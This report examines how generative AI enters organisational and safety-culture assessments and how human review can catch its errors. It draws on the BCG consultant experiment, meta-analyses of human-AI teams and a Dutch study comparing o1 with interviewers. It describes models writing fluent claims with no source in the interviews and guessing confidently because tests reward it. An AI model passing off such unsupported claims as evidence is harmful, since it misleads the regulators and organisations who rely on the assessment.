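# Human review and oversight of generative AI in organisational analysis and assessment

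## Organisational assessment and where generative AI enters it

An organisational assessment is a structured judgement about how an organisation works. Assessors build it from interviews, surveys, documents or observation, and usually deliver it as a written report, sometimes with a rating. Companies commission assessments of their own organisations, as do regulators and governments for the companies and programmes they oversee. Most of the raw material is language, so assessors now use generative AI (models that produce text or other content on instruction, here mostly large language models).

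Safety-culture assessors examine how people at a hazardous site treat risk in practice, for example whether they report incidents and whether a supervisor will halt a job. *From transcript to insights* (Steijn, van de Loo and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews for such assessments at two Dutch geothermal organisations, held in late 2024 to produce reports for a government regulator. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered up to 14 set themes, including leadership, maintenance and work with subcontractors. For each theme, the interviewers recorded what was going well and what could be improved, with quotes and practical examples. The final step of their method is to rate the organisation on a scale from 1 ("pathological") to 5 ("generative").

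Governments use assurance reviews to judge whether a large programme is likely to succeed. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) arranges them for high-risk UK public projects. NISTA's *A Briefing Note for the Review Team* (2026) describes how a small team reads the programme's documents, interviews the people involved and checks the documents and interviews against each other. The team then gives a rating of Red, Amber or Green and makes recommendations, with six to eight as a guide. The official responsible for the programme may correct facts in the draft but may not negotiate the rating. The team can recommend stopping a programme but has no authority to stop it.

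In a staff-survey diagnosis, an analyst reads the written comments alongside the questionnaire scores to work out, for example, why scores have dropped in one department. The UK's Government Internal Audit Agency (GIAA) has applied its own text-analysis tool to its responses to the Civil Service People Survey, one of several internal uses that GIAA (2023) lists.

Whereas an employee appraisal judges a named person and may affect their pay or job, an organisational assessment judges a site or programme, and the people interviewed provide evidence about it. NISTA therefore tells its reviewers to keep interviewees' views non-attributable. Findings can still reflect on an individual. If a site has only one maintenance manager, for example, a finding that maintenance planning is weak implicates that manager however the assessors word it.

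### The stages, from interview to recommendation

Assessment starts with collecting material, and people still do most of it. They choose whom to interview, decide which documents matter and hold the conversations. A model can help them prepare. GIAA's *Sharing our AI expertise* (2024) describes one in-house tool that takes a business objective and suggests risks an auditor might explore, and another that extracts information from long documents and compares them. The risk tool ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so the post shows what auditors used such tools for but is little evidence of how well a current one performs.

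Next, software transcribes the recordings. The Dutch team used WhisperX, an open-source speech-recognition tool, and judged its transcripts imperfect but good enough for the model to interpret correctly. But a transcription error can pass unnoticed through every later stage. If the software drops the "not" from "we do not isolate the pump first", the reversed statement still reads naturally, and only someone who goes back to the recording, or who was in the room, will notice.

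Sorting by theme is the first stage at which a language model does what an analyst would recognise as analysis. In the Dutch interviews, people talked about safety communication while discussing leadership, so the model had to find relevant passages wherever they occurred. Steijn and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024, one transcript at a time. They instructed it to list claims under each of the 14 themes, include concrete examples, and add no interpretation. A claim here is one checkable statement, such as "supervisors stop unsafe work".

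Synthesis then merges the interviews into a single account. The Dutch researchers gave the model a second instruction, this time with the summaries as input rather than the transcripts. The model had to end each claim with the numbers of the interviews it came from, so that a reader could follow the claim back to a summary and from there to a passage in a transcript, a property called traceability. For the first organisation, the model produced a report of 114 claims from seven interviews.

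Merging, unlike sorting, requires a person or a model to decide when two remarks amount to the same claim, how many people must say something before it is taken to describe the site, and what to write when the manager and the fitter disagree. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (Nafizah, Salihu and Jibril, 2025), a rapid evidence review for the public funder UK Research and Innovation, concluded that language models summarise large documents reliably but are much less reliable at evidence synthesis. Evidence synthesis usually means combining studies, so the finding applies to interviews only by analogy, and the reviewers call the evidence sparse. Still, it suggests that a model's success in summarising one transcript is a poor guide to how well it will merge twelve.

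The judgement follows synthesis and may take the form of a score. A model can easily output a colour or a number, but it is less clear what that rating would be based on. NISTA's *Guide to Preparing an Assurance Review Report* warns reviewers that the rating "is not a calculation". They may informally score elements such as cost, governance and skills, but they must also consider how the parts fit together, because a programme with many excellent parts that are out of step with each other can still rate low. They must also use professional judgement about the chance of success when there is no clear evidence either way. Steijn's team had not yet asked the model for a ladder score and listed it as a next step. For funding decisions, Nafizah and colleagues would confine AI to administrative work such as pre-screening applications, and keep it out of peer review and the final decision.

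The assessment ends with recommendations. NISTA wants each one tied to a risk the team has identified, and its reviewers rank them by urgency. A model can draft a plausible remedy for every weakness on a list, and the Dutch team plans to use one for this. But whether the organisation can carry out a remedy may depend on a budget or a working relationship that no interviewee mentioned.

### Why fluent text can lack support

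At every stage where a model drafts text, it can produce a sentence that reads well but has no evidence to support it. This is commonly called hallucination, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define as inaccurate or fabricated content presented as though it were factual. For assessments, a more useful concept is the unsupported claim, which may be true but which nobody can trace to the source material.

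In the Dutch study, Steijn and colleagues checked 34 claims from the drafted report by hand and found two with no supporting passage. Neither was untrue. One stated that certain reassessments could help improve both the technical condition of the installation and the organisational arrangements around it. This was a sensible inference, but no interviewee had made it, and a reader of the report would have taken it for something people at the site said. The better-known failure is the invented reference, which the business magazine Raconteur describes in reports by large consultancies. Readers can look up a reference to see whether it exists, but they can check an over-reaching summary sentence only if the report gives its sources claim by claim.

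A language model builds text by predicting what is likely to come next, given its training and the material in front of it, so it can produce a likely sentence that has no source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors arise through ordinary statistical pressure wherever a model cannot tell true statements from false ones in training, and that they persist because the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing then never scores worse than abstaining, however poor the odds. A model with a 20% chance of being right expects 0.2 points from guessing and zero from abstaining.

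Human ratings push models in the same direction. Developers tune models on people's ratings of their answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs, which would make managing and disclosing hallucinations the practical aims. However, it also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

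Much of this work concerns facts about the world that a model must recall. Summarising a transcript should be easier, because the model is given the relevant text. A proof about all possible inputs does not establish how many claims in a particular report will be unsupported, so someone has to count them.

### A running example, and who has to act

In an invented case, assessors interview 12 of the 400 employees at an industrial site, or 3% of the workforce. Software transcribes the recordings, and a model sorts the material by theme and drafts a report of 120 claims, each followed by interview numbers. One claim reads "Supervisors stop unsafe work (interviews 2, 5, 9)".

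The scale is close to that of the Dutch report. If the draft had the same share of untraceable claims as the Dutch sample, about seven of its 120 claims would have no source passage. This estimate is uncertain because only 34 claims were checked in the Dutch sample, all from four chosen themes. The number could plausibly be as low as one or higher than twenty.

What happens to those claims depends on how the organisation arranges oversight. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) notes that the field has no standard terms for this and cites one scheme that places the human in, on, over, under or along the loop. Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to several separate traditions. In aviation the human is there to prevent harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise an action, and in machine learning to supply responses from which the system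 can learn. For assessment work, a simple way to distinguish these arrangements is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

Under a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must review or approve an output before anyone uses it. At the 400-person site, the report cannot go out until an analyst has accepted, corrected or struck out each of the 120 claims.

Under a human-on-the-loop arrangement, outputs go into use by default while a person monitors them and can step in. The same 120 claims go straight to the colleagues who score the site, and the analyst can withdraw any that look wrong, but they all stay in use if she is too busy to check them that week.

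Automation means that the model's output is treated as the judgement. The site's managers receive the synthesis as the finding, and no analyst is assigned to review it. In augmentation, the model helps an analyst who still makes the judgement herself. A human-in-the-loop rule does not guarantee augmentation. An analyst who approves 120 claims in ten minutes has complied with the rule, but the result can hardly be called her judgement.

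### How widely consultancies use these tools

Consultancies carry out many assessments for clients, and by their own account they already use AI heavily. The Management Consultancies Association's *UK Consultants Forecast Higher Growth* (2026), a press release on the trade body's member survey, reports that 77% of firms have integrated AI into their systems or enabled employees to use AI models, and that 76% use AI to search for information and do research, up 9% on the year before. About half (52%) name the rapid rise of AI as the industry's leading challenge, with firms facing higher costs and some doubt about whether clients will pay. The association's chief executive told Raconteur that around 69% of firms use AI for data analysis and around two thirds use it for written content and automation.

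This is a trade body's own survey, and its members sell advice on AI, though an independent research firm, Savanta, ran it and surveyed over 1,000 consultants. The release reports shares of firms, but the answers came from individual consultants, and it doesn't give the number of firms. The 77% also counts a firm that merely permits a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its workflow. The questions cover AI in general, not just generative AI. The trade body's members make up around half of UK consulting, according to Oxford Economics' *MCA Annual Industry Report 2026* (2026).

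The *Consulting Barometer* (2026) from emlyon, a French business school, similarly reports 72% daily use of AI in consulting. In *The Role of Generative AI in Management Consulting*, a master's thesis based on 18 interviews at consultancies in Germany, Nöcker (2026) found that generative AI mainly speeds up research and content production and shifts effort towards evaluation and judgement. Eighteen interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they illustrate the division of labour that advocates of augmentation have in mind.

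None of these figures separates out interview analysis or culture assessment. In the related field of policy evaluation, Nafizah and colleagues found that most uses were still experimental and that little was known about everyday adoption. There is therefore fairly good evidence that consultancies use AI heavily, but its use in assessments is mostly inferred.

### The case in five premises

Five premises underlie the case for introducing a model into this work in stages, as an aid to analysts who review its output.

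1. **The model helps with part of the work.** It can transcribe, sort and summarise material well enough to save analysts real effort or to show them something they would have missed.
2. **Part of the work needs knowledge the model lacks.** What a remark means at this site may depend on history, relationships or local usage that nobody put into the transcripts.
3. **Reviewers can catch the model's errors.** An analyst with the draft and the sources can find the claims that are unsupported or misread, and has the power to correct or reject them.
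4. **Staged use shows where the model fails.** An organisation that begins with limited use, and compares the results with what people produce, will discover the faults before it depends on the tool.
5. **Someone can be made answerable.** A named person can sign the finished assessment and answer for what it contains.

The case for human review assumes that the model lacks some of the knowledge the work requires and that reviewers can catch its errors. If the model had all that knowledge, the analyst at the 400-person site would add cost and perhaps errors, which is roughly what some critics argue. Other critics hold that reviewers cannot catch the errors. If they are right, her approval protects nobody, and her signature makes her answerable for mistakes she had no real chance of seeing.

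## Dividing the work between analyst and model

An arrangement counts as augmentation only if the model's output gives the analyst something she can use, such as a draft or a list of passages she overlooked, and she decides each finding for reasons she could defend without mentioning the model. Suppose a manager at the 400-person site asks why the report says that supervisors stop unsafe work. Regardless of who signed the report, the analyst made the judgement herself if she can answer that three people described it happening and that she found their accounts credible, but she left it to the model if she can only say that the claim was in the draft.

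The definition doesn't specify whether the analyst or the model goes first. The order matters because it determines whether the analyst sees the model's output before forming her own view.

### Drafter, second reader and critic

A model works as a first drafter when it processes the 12 transcripts and writes the 120 claims before the analyst starts. Steijn and colleagues used their model this way on the Dutch interviews. The analyst first sees the material as a tidy list, where "Supervisors stop unsafe work (interviews 2, 5, 9)" already looks like a finding. She can check this claim against the three transcripts it cites. But if a fitter in interview 7 described a supervisor who let a risky job go ahead, nothing in the draft leads her to that remark. She will find it only if she reads transcripts that the claim does not cite. This arrangement saves the most time, provided she does not reread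 all the transcripts.

A model used as a second reader comes in after the analyst has read the transcripts and written her own draft. It receives both and lists passages that the draft overlooks or that contradict it. The analyst has therefore read the fitter's remark in his own words, and if she forgets it while drafting, the model may note that interview 7 does not fit the draft. If a note is mistaken, she can check the passage in a minute or two. However, because she has already done the whole analysis by hand, this arrangement can save little time, so its benefit has to come from a better report.

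A critic also starts from the analyst's draft, but it is instructed to argue against her conclusions. For the claim about supervisors, it might point out that interviewees 2, 5 and 9 all work the day shift, or that two of them are supervisors describing themselves. The analyst has done her own reasoning before she sees the objections, and none of the critic's text goes into the report. However, a model can produce an objection to almost anything, and an analyst who gives way too easily may weaken a sound finding.

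An organisation can mix these roles, for instance by having the model draft the maintenance theme and act as second reader on leadership. In most experiments, people decide after seeing the AI's answer, which is closest to the first-drafter role. There is much less evidence on using AI as a second reader or critic.

### An experiment with 758 consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026, *Organization Science*) reports the best-known experiment on consultants and generative AI. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. They worked in mid-2023 with GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Their performance in the experiment could affect their annual bonuses.

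Each consultant took part in one of two experiments. Everyone first did a practice task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

In the product arm, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch. Their 18 tasks included listing ideas, segmenting the market and writing a press release. Three people graded each answer independently. The researchers tested the tasks beforehand to confirm that GPT-4 could produce useful answers from simple prompts.

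The other arm looks much more like an organisational assessment. Its 373 consultants advised the chief executive of Kleding, a fictitious clothing company, on which of three brands to invest in, and only one was the right answer. They had a financial spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed what the figures meant, although the spreadsheet seemed sufficient by itself. The researchers adjusted the case until GPT-4 gave the wrong recommendation when prompted with the instructions, the figures and the interviews.

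| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus prompting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product arm: average quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Product arm: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand arm: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand arm: coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand arm: average time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |

In the product arm, consultants with GPT-4 did better on every measure and worked about 25% faster. Those with weaker baseline scores gained the most. Footwear-design specialists later regraded the answers and found an even larger improvement.

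In the brand arm, consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner than those without it but were right less often, by 19 percentage points with the two AI groups combined. Their memos still scored higher for coherence. The coherence graders did not know which brand was correct, much like a partner reading a colleague's finished report. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without. That puts their wrong answers at about 7 out of 10, above the average of just under 6 for correct answers written without AI. Only 105 answers were wrong, so the size of this gap is uncertain. But a reader who judged these memos by how well argued they were could not have picked out the wrong ones.

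The prompting guidance did not help. BCG says the half-hour training included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a caution against relying on it heavily for such problems. BCG suspects that the training made people overconfident. The difference between the trained and untrained groups was significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence that training did harm is fairly weak. The evidence that the warning failed to protect people is much stronger, since the warned group did far worse than the group with no AI. Many participants told BCG informally that they found GPT-4's rationale very convincing. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite further work suggesting that the persuasiveness of generative AI adds to the risk.

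### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the limit of what AI can usefully do as a "jagged technological frontier". People using AI do better on tasks inside the frontier and worse on tasks outside it. The frontier is jagged because it does not follow difficulty as people experience it, so two steps that an analyst finds equally hard may fall on opposite sides. The models of that time, for example, could come up with good product ideas but still make mistakes in basic arithmetic. An analyst therefore cannot divide the work simply by handing over the easy tasks and keeping the hard ones.

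Trained consultants could not see where the frontier lay, even though they knew this sort of work well because BCG uses similar cases in its job interviews. Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute this to features of the technology. Models have abilities that nobody set out to build, and these abilities change with each release. Their wrong answers are plausible. Developers also gave little guidance on what the tools were good for, so people learned by trial and error. An analyst who has just received an excellent summary from a model has some reason to trust its next output, and may not notice that the next step is a different kind of task.

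The experiment included only one task outside the frontier, a serious limitation that Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge. Because they chose that task so that GPT-4 would fail, the result cannot show how much consulting work lies outside the frontier. The participants were also early in their careers. Although the design guaranteed that the model would give bad advice, participants could still have rejected it, and 84% of comparable consultants could solve the case unaided.

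### What newer models change

Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, and a 2026 model might well solve the Kleding case at the first attempt. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expected new models to handle tasks that GPT-4 could not.

Results on professional work have improved. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark built from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which. In 2025 they judged the deliverables of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores warrant some caution because OpenAI both created the test and reported the results. The grading is also partly a matter of taste, as two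 human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time in the original study.

GDPval also leaves out much of what an assessor does. It excludes work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, and each prompt supplies the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Models in the 2025 study also did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and did steadily worse as tasks got longer. A site assessment takes far more than two hours, and the assessor doesn't have the full context at the start.

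In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole job.

The Remote Labor Index, another benchmark, gives a very different impression of the same models. It contains 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A model's score is the share of projects on which evaluators rate its work at least as good as a professional's. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The highest score was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. The best score when the index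 came out was 2.5%.

GPT-5.5 therefore matched professionals in about 85% of comparisons on one set of paid work and on about 6% of projects in another. Price explains little of this difference, since the freelance projects average $600 and Patwardhan and colleagues value the tasks in their public test set at about $400. The two sets contain different kinds of work and have different graders, so the exact size of the gap means little. Still, a manager who had seen only one of these scores would badly misjudge what the model could do.

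Some tests come closer to consulting. *APEX-Agents* (2026) includes 160 tasks written by management consultants, in which a model must find the relevant information in a project's files and software. In January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 22.7% of them at the first attempt. Several stronger models have appeared since, so that score is out of date. *BankerToolBench* (2026), developed with 502 investment bankers, sets tasks that take a banker up to 21 hours and produce several linked files. One of the main failures was inconsistency between files. The equivalent in an assessment would be a summary that rates maintenance planning as strong when the findings behind it include missed inspections.

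The newest models still perform unevenly across tasks. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for OpenAI's September 2026 flagship model, lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research-mathematics benchmark. For professional work, it lists 41.4% on AutomationBench and 40.9% on OpenAI's own data science tasks. These percentages are not directly comparable, since a low score may only mean that the questions are hard. But very few people could attempt the mathematics, while many analysts do data science for a living.

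So the unevenness found in 2023 probably remains, though the task that GPT-4 failed may no longer be a problem. This makes it harder for analysts to rely on experience, because a weakness they learned about last year may be gone and a new one may have appeared. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can judge a site's safety culture from interviews, and only comparisons on real interview material can show this.

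### The case for leaving the analyst out

Better models also strengthen the argument for automation. If a model does a task better than the analyst, her involvement might only make the result worse.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on how well people and AI work together. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper uses "human augmentation" to mean that people do better with AI than without it, and "human-AI synergy" to mean that the combination does better than either people or AI alone. Both terms describe results, whereas augmentation in an organisational assessment is a way of arranging the work and may produce neither result.

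They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores and corrects for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means a gap of half a standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On average, the experimenters would have got better performance by using only the stronger party.

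The type of task made a statistically significant difference. On decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27. On creation tasks, where they produce something open-ended such as a text, it did better by 0.19, though with only 34 results that advantage could be due to chance. An assessment includes both types of task. Writing up a theme is a creation task, while choosing Red, Amber or Green and judging whether two remarks make the same claim are decision tasks.

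Whether people or the AI performed better alone made a still larger difference. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one study in which people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On a bird-identification task in the same study, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

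Review can make a report less accurate if the analyst changes claims that the model got right. Let *m* be the share of claims the model gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the analyst corrects, and *w* the share of its correct claims that she wrongly changes. After her review, the share of correct claims is *m*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *m*)*c*. Review therefore improves the report only if (1 − *m*)*c* is greater than *mw*.

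Suppose the model gets 108 of the 120 claims right and the analyst corrects half of the 12 errors, a gain of six claims. If she also wrongly changes one in twenty of the correct claims, she loses about five, so her review achieves almost nothing. Now suppose a better model gets 114 right. At the same rates, she gains three claims and loses nearly six. She would have to become more careful about overruling the model to avoid making the results worse.

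The BCG product arm shows signs of this. Consultants' answers tended to rank about 17 percentile points lower for every 10% they diverged from GPT-4's draft. This is a correlation, and the consultants who rewrote most may have differed in other ways. Reviewing the wider literature, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where AI is already stronger on decisions with checkable answers, adding a person has repeatedly made results worse unless someone designed the collaboration deliberately.

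Most of the AI in the 2024 meta-analysis was not generative, and the main result changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect, which might have suggested that the problem was fading.

The same team's follow-up gives little support to that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI and use 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Where experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (0.52 to 0.18). Removing outlying experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

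That second comparison rests on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because most studies did not test the AI alone. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average poorly predicts the result in any particular workplace. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the follow-up, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study. The follow-up's agreement with their earlier, conventional review makes the result easier to believe, but the exact figures deserve less confidence than their reported precision implies.

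### When the evidence favours augmentation

The evidence favours augmentation most clearly when the alternative is an analyst working alone, as in an organisation that has always done its assessments by hand. Both meta-analyses found a clear average gain from adding AI in that comparison. The Kleding case is the exception. The consultants were far better than GPT-4 at the task, and the 2024 meta-analysis found that combinations did best in that situation, yet access to the model made the consultants worse. Evidently, a convincing answer from the model can harm the work of even a more capable analyst if she sees it before forming her own. A second-reader arrangement might avoid this problem, but the experiment did not test one.

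The evidence favours augmentation over the model working alone only if the analyst contributes something the model lacks. At the 400-person site she might know, though no transcript mentions it, that "the old system" means a permit scheme abandoned after an accident. If she has the same 12 transcripts as the model and sorts passages less accurately, the meta-analyses suggest that her line-by-line changes will make the sorting worse. Keeping her in that step would need another justification. Vaccaro and colleagues recognise that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and their results cover only the kinds of performance that researchers chose to measure.

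An organisation can follow the advice to use whichever is better only if it knows which is better. The experimenters could find out because they had a way to score every answer. An organisation can do something similar for transcription, by comparing a sample with the recordings, and to some extent for sorting. It can't do this for a culture rating, because there is no list of correct ratings to compare it with. The meta-analyses therefore don't show that a model should make that judgement, or that an analyst assisted by a model makes it better than the model alone.

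Dividing the work between analyst and model looks more promising than having both do the same task. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned fixed sub-tasks to the person and the AI, which is too few to establish anything. In the 2026 follow-up, combinations with some division of labour did better both against people alone and against the stronger of person and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may have differed in other ways and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. At the 400-person site, the model would do the sorting if it passes a trial, and the analyst would decide what conflicting accounts mean and what rating they justify.

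## How closely model analyses match those of experienced assessors

An organisation can test whether a model sorts interview material reliably by having experienced people and the model analyse the same interviews separately, then comparing the results. Steijn and colleagues, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, did this with the safety-culture interviews at the two Dutch geothermal firms. The State Supervision of Mines, the Dutch mining regulator, funded the study. The interviewers had an average of 14 years of experience with this interview method.

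The study tested the model on summarising what people said, not on scoring organisations or documents. A model that summarises well may still score badly, and evidence from medicine suggests that scoring needs more caution.

### The safety-culture interviews

TNO's interviewers held seven interviews at one firm and ten at the other, and used their notes for their own analysis. A researcher who had not attended the interviews, and didn't know what people had said in them, then ran the recordings through the transcription software and the transcripts through OpenAI's o1. The model summarised each interview, then merged the summaries into one report per firm without using the transcripts.

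Steijn and colleagues concentrated on the firm with seven interviews and used the other for comparison. They don't say whether they refined their instructions to the model on these same interviews. If they did, the results would look better than those from a first attempt at a new site.

| Comparison | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewers' statements against the model's summaries of single interviews | Whether the model picks up what the interviewers noted | 42 of 44 found (95%) |
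| Interviewers' statements against the model's merged report | Whether those points survive the merging | 27 of 42 found (64%) |
| Two merged reports from the same seven interviews | Whether the model gives the same answer twice | 75.7% of claims overlap |
| Merged reports on the two firms | Whether the claims are specific to a firm | 27.4% of claims overlap |
| Claims in the merged report against the transcripts | Whether each claim has a source | 32 of 34 traced |

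The first two comparisons cover four themes: productivity versus safety, the supervisor's role, maintenance, and complexity and resilience. The 95% figure shows that o1 missed very little of what the interviewers had recorded about these themes. It does not measure what else the model put in its summaries, because extra claims, right or wrong, would not have lowered it.

Seven interviews and 14 themes gave 98 combinations. In 16 of these, the model produced claims where the interviewers had no notes, and in six, the interviewers had notes where the model produced no claims. The model may have picked up remarks from elsewhere in the conversation that the interviewers had filed under another theme, or it may have put material under the wrong themes. The researchers had not yet checked the transcripts to find out.

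Steijn and colleagues gave o1 the same seven transcripts again and found that 75.7% of the claims had a counterpart in the other report. At that rate, about 29 of the 120 claims at the 400-person site would have no counterpart, and the analyst wouldn't know which ones unless she ran the model twice. They point out that people would also write a different report if they analysed the same transcripts again with no memory of the first attempt. That is surely true, but they didn't measure it, so there is no human figure for comparison. A model can also make the same mistake in both runs, so consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

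The comparison between firms tests for a different fault, the use of stock phrases about safety culture that would make the two reports nearly the same. The reports overlapped by 27.4%, so o1 clearly did not do this. (The paper gives the overlap as 33 claims out of 241, which is 13.7%. The 27.4% figure is right if each match counts once in each report.) Strengths overlapped more than weaknesses, at 32.8% against 21.2%. Some praise fits almost any firm, such as the claim that leaders are visible and approachable on the work floor. The overlap figures show that the two reports differ, but not whether their differences match those between the firms.

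All these overlap figures depend on someone's judgement of whether two claims match. For the comparisons between reports, the researchers relied mainly on each claim's short label and read the full text when in doubt. So two claims labelled "management supports safety" could count as a match even if the examples under them described quite different practices.

### Why the merged report agreed less

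Agreement with the interviewers fell from 95% to 64% once the model had merged the summaries. Steijn and colleagues offer two explanations. The model had by then interpreted the material twice, and each round could move its analysis further from the interviewers'. The interviewers also tended to list practical examples as separate statements, and the model did not.

The difference in listing is partly due to format. If an interviewer records two occasions on which a supervisor stopped a job, and the model writes one claim that supervisors stop unsafe work, the report loses detail but keeps the finding. Losing a point altogether is more serious, and this can easily happen when claims are merged. The 32 report claims that the researchers traced to the transcripts were based on 65 claims in the summaries, or about two each. At the 400-person site, the fitter's story about a supervisor who let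 a risky job go ahead could appear in the summary of interview 7 but be lost when the model combines the 12 summaries. If the summary of interview 7 omits the story, the model can't restore it when combining them.

The two percentages also appear to have different baselines. The 95% compares the model's summaries with the interviewers' notes, while the 64% compares its merged report with the interviewers' own report. The interviewers also had to choose what to keep when they wrote up their notes, so some of the disagreement comes from the model and the interviewers making different but reasonable choices from the same material.

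Earlier studies that Steijn and colleagues cite found 71% and 80% overlap between themes identified by people and by AI. Themes are broader than individual statements, so they are easier to match. With only 42 statements, the 95% interval around o1's 64% runs from about 49% to 77%, so its result could easily be in line with the 71% figure.

### Interviewers' notes are not the truth

These percentages are based on the assumption that the interviewers were correct, so every departure from their notes counts as an error by the model. Steijn and colleagues themselves question this assumption, because nobody knows what the best possible summary of the interviews would be. They think neither the interviewers nor the model got everything right.

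An interviewer takes notes while running a conversation, so she writes down what strikes her as important. Long experience helps her recognise a telling remark, but it also leads her to expect certain answers. The researchers list confirmation bias and selective framing as human weaknesses, and say that models tend to give too much weight to statements people repeat and too little to rare but meaningful ones. If the interviewer's notes and the model's analysis disagree, either could be wrong.

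They recommend treating the two analyses as equally valid and investigating the differences. Someone would check each finding that appears in only one analysis against the transcripts, or discuss it with the interviewees or an outside expert. This would also help with another weakness of the percentages, which count every statement equally. Fifteen of the interviewers' statements were missing from the merged report, and the percentages don't show whether these were all minor examples or included the most important point about maintenance.

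### What two untraceable claims in 34 can establish

Of the 34 claims checked, two were untraceable, a rate of 5.9%, and both were inferences. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be much lower or higher, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 20%.

So the sample is good evidence that o1 invented less than a third of its report. It is too small to show whether the model's hallucination rate was above or below the 2.4% that Steijn and colleagues quote for o1 from a public leaderboard. To estimate a rate of about 6% to within three percentage points, they would have had to check roughly 240 claims, almost exactly the number in both firms' reports combined.

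Even that wide interval is valid only for a random sample, but the researchers checked all the claims under four themes, one of which, "cavern stability", does not appear in their list of 14. If o1 drew more inferences under some themes than others, the true rate could lie outside the interval. A sample can also only estimate how many untraceable claims a report contains, not identify those in the unchecked part.

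### The government's consultation tools

UK government departments have run much larger comparisons on responses to public consultations. These responses number in the thousands and most are short, so they are closer to the written comments in a staff survey than to hour-long interviews. Analysts draw up a list of themes and record which ones each response mentions.

Consult is an AI tool that proposes themes for each consultation question. Policy officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns the themes to responses. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, evaluated it on a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation about reforming disability benefits (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025). In the evaluation, 125 people reviewed the themes Consult had assigned to 87,738 responses.

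The team measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*). Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. The formula is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response and Consult assigns only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

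Consult scored an average of 0.816 against a single reviewer, whereas two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, and pairs of reviewers gave identical answers for 65%. Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

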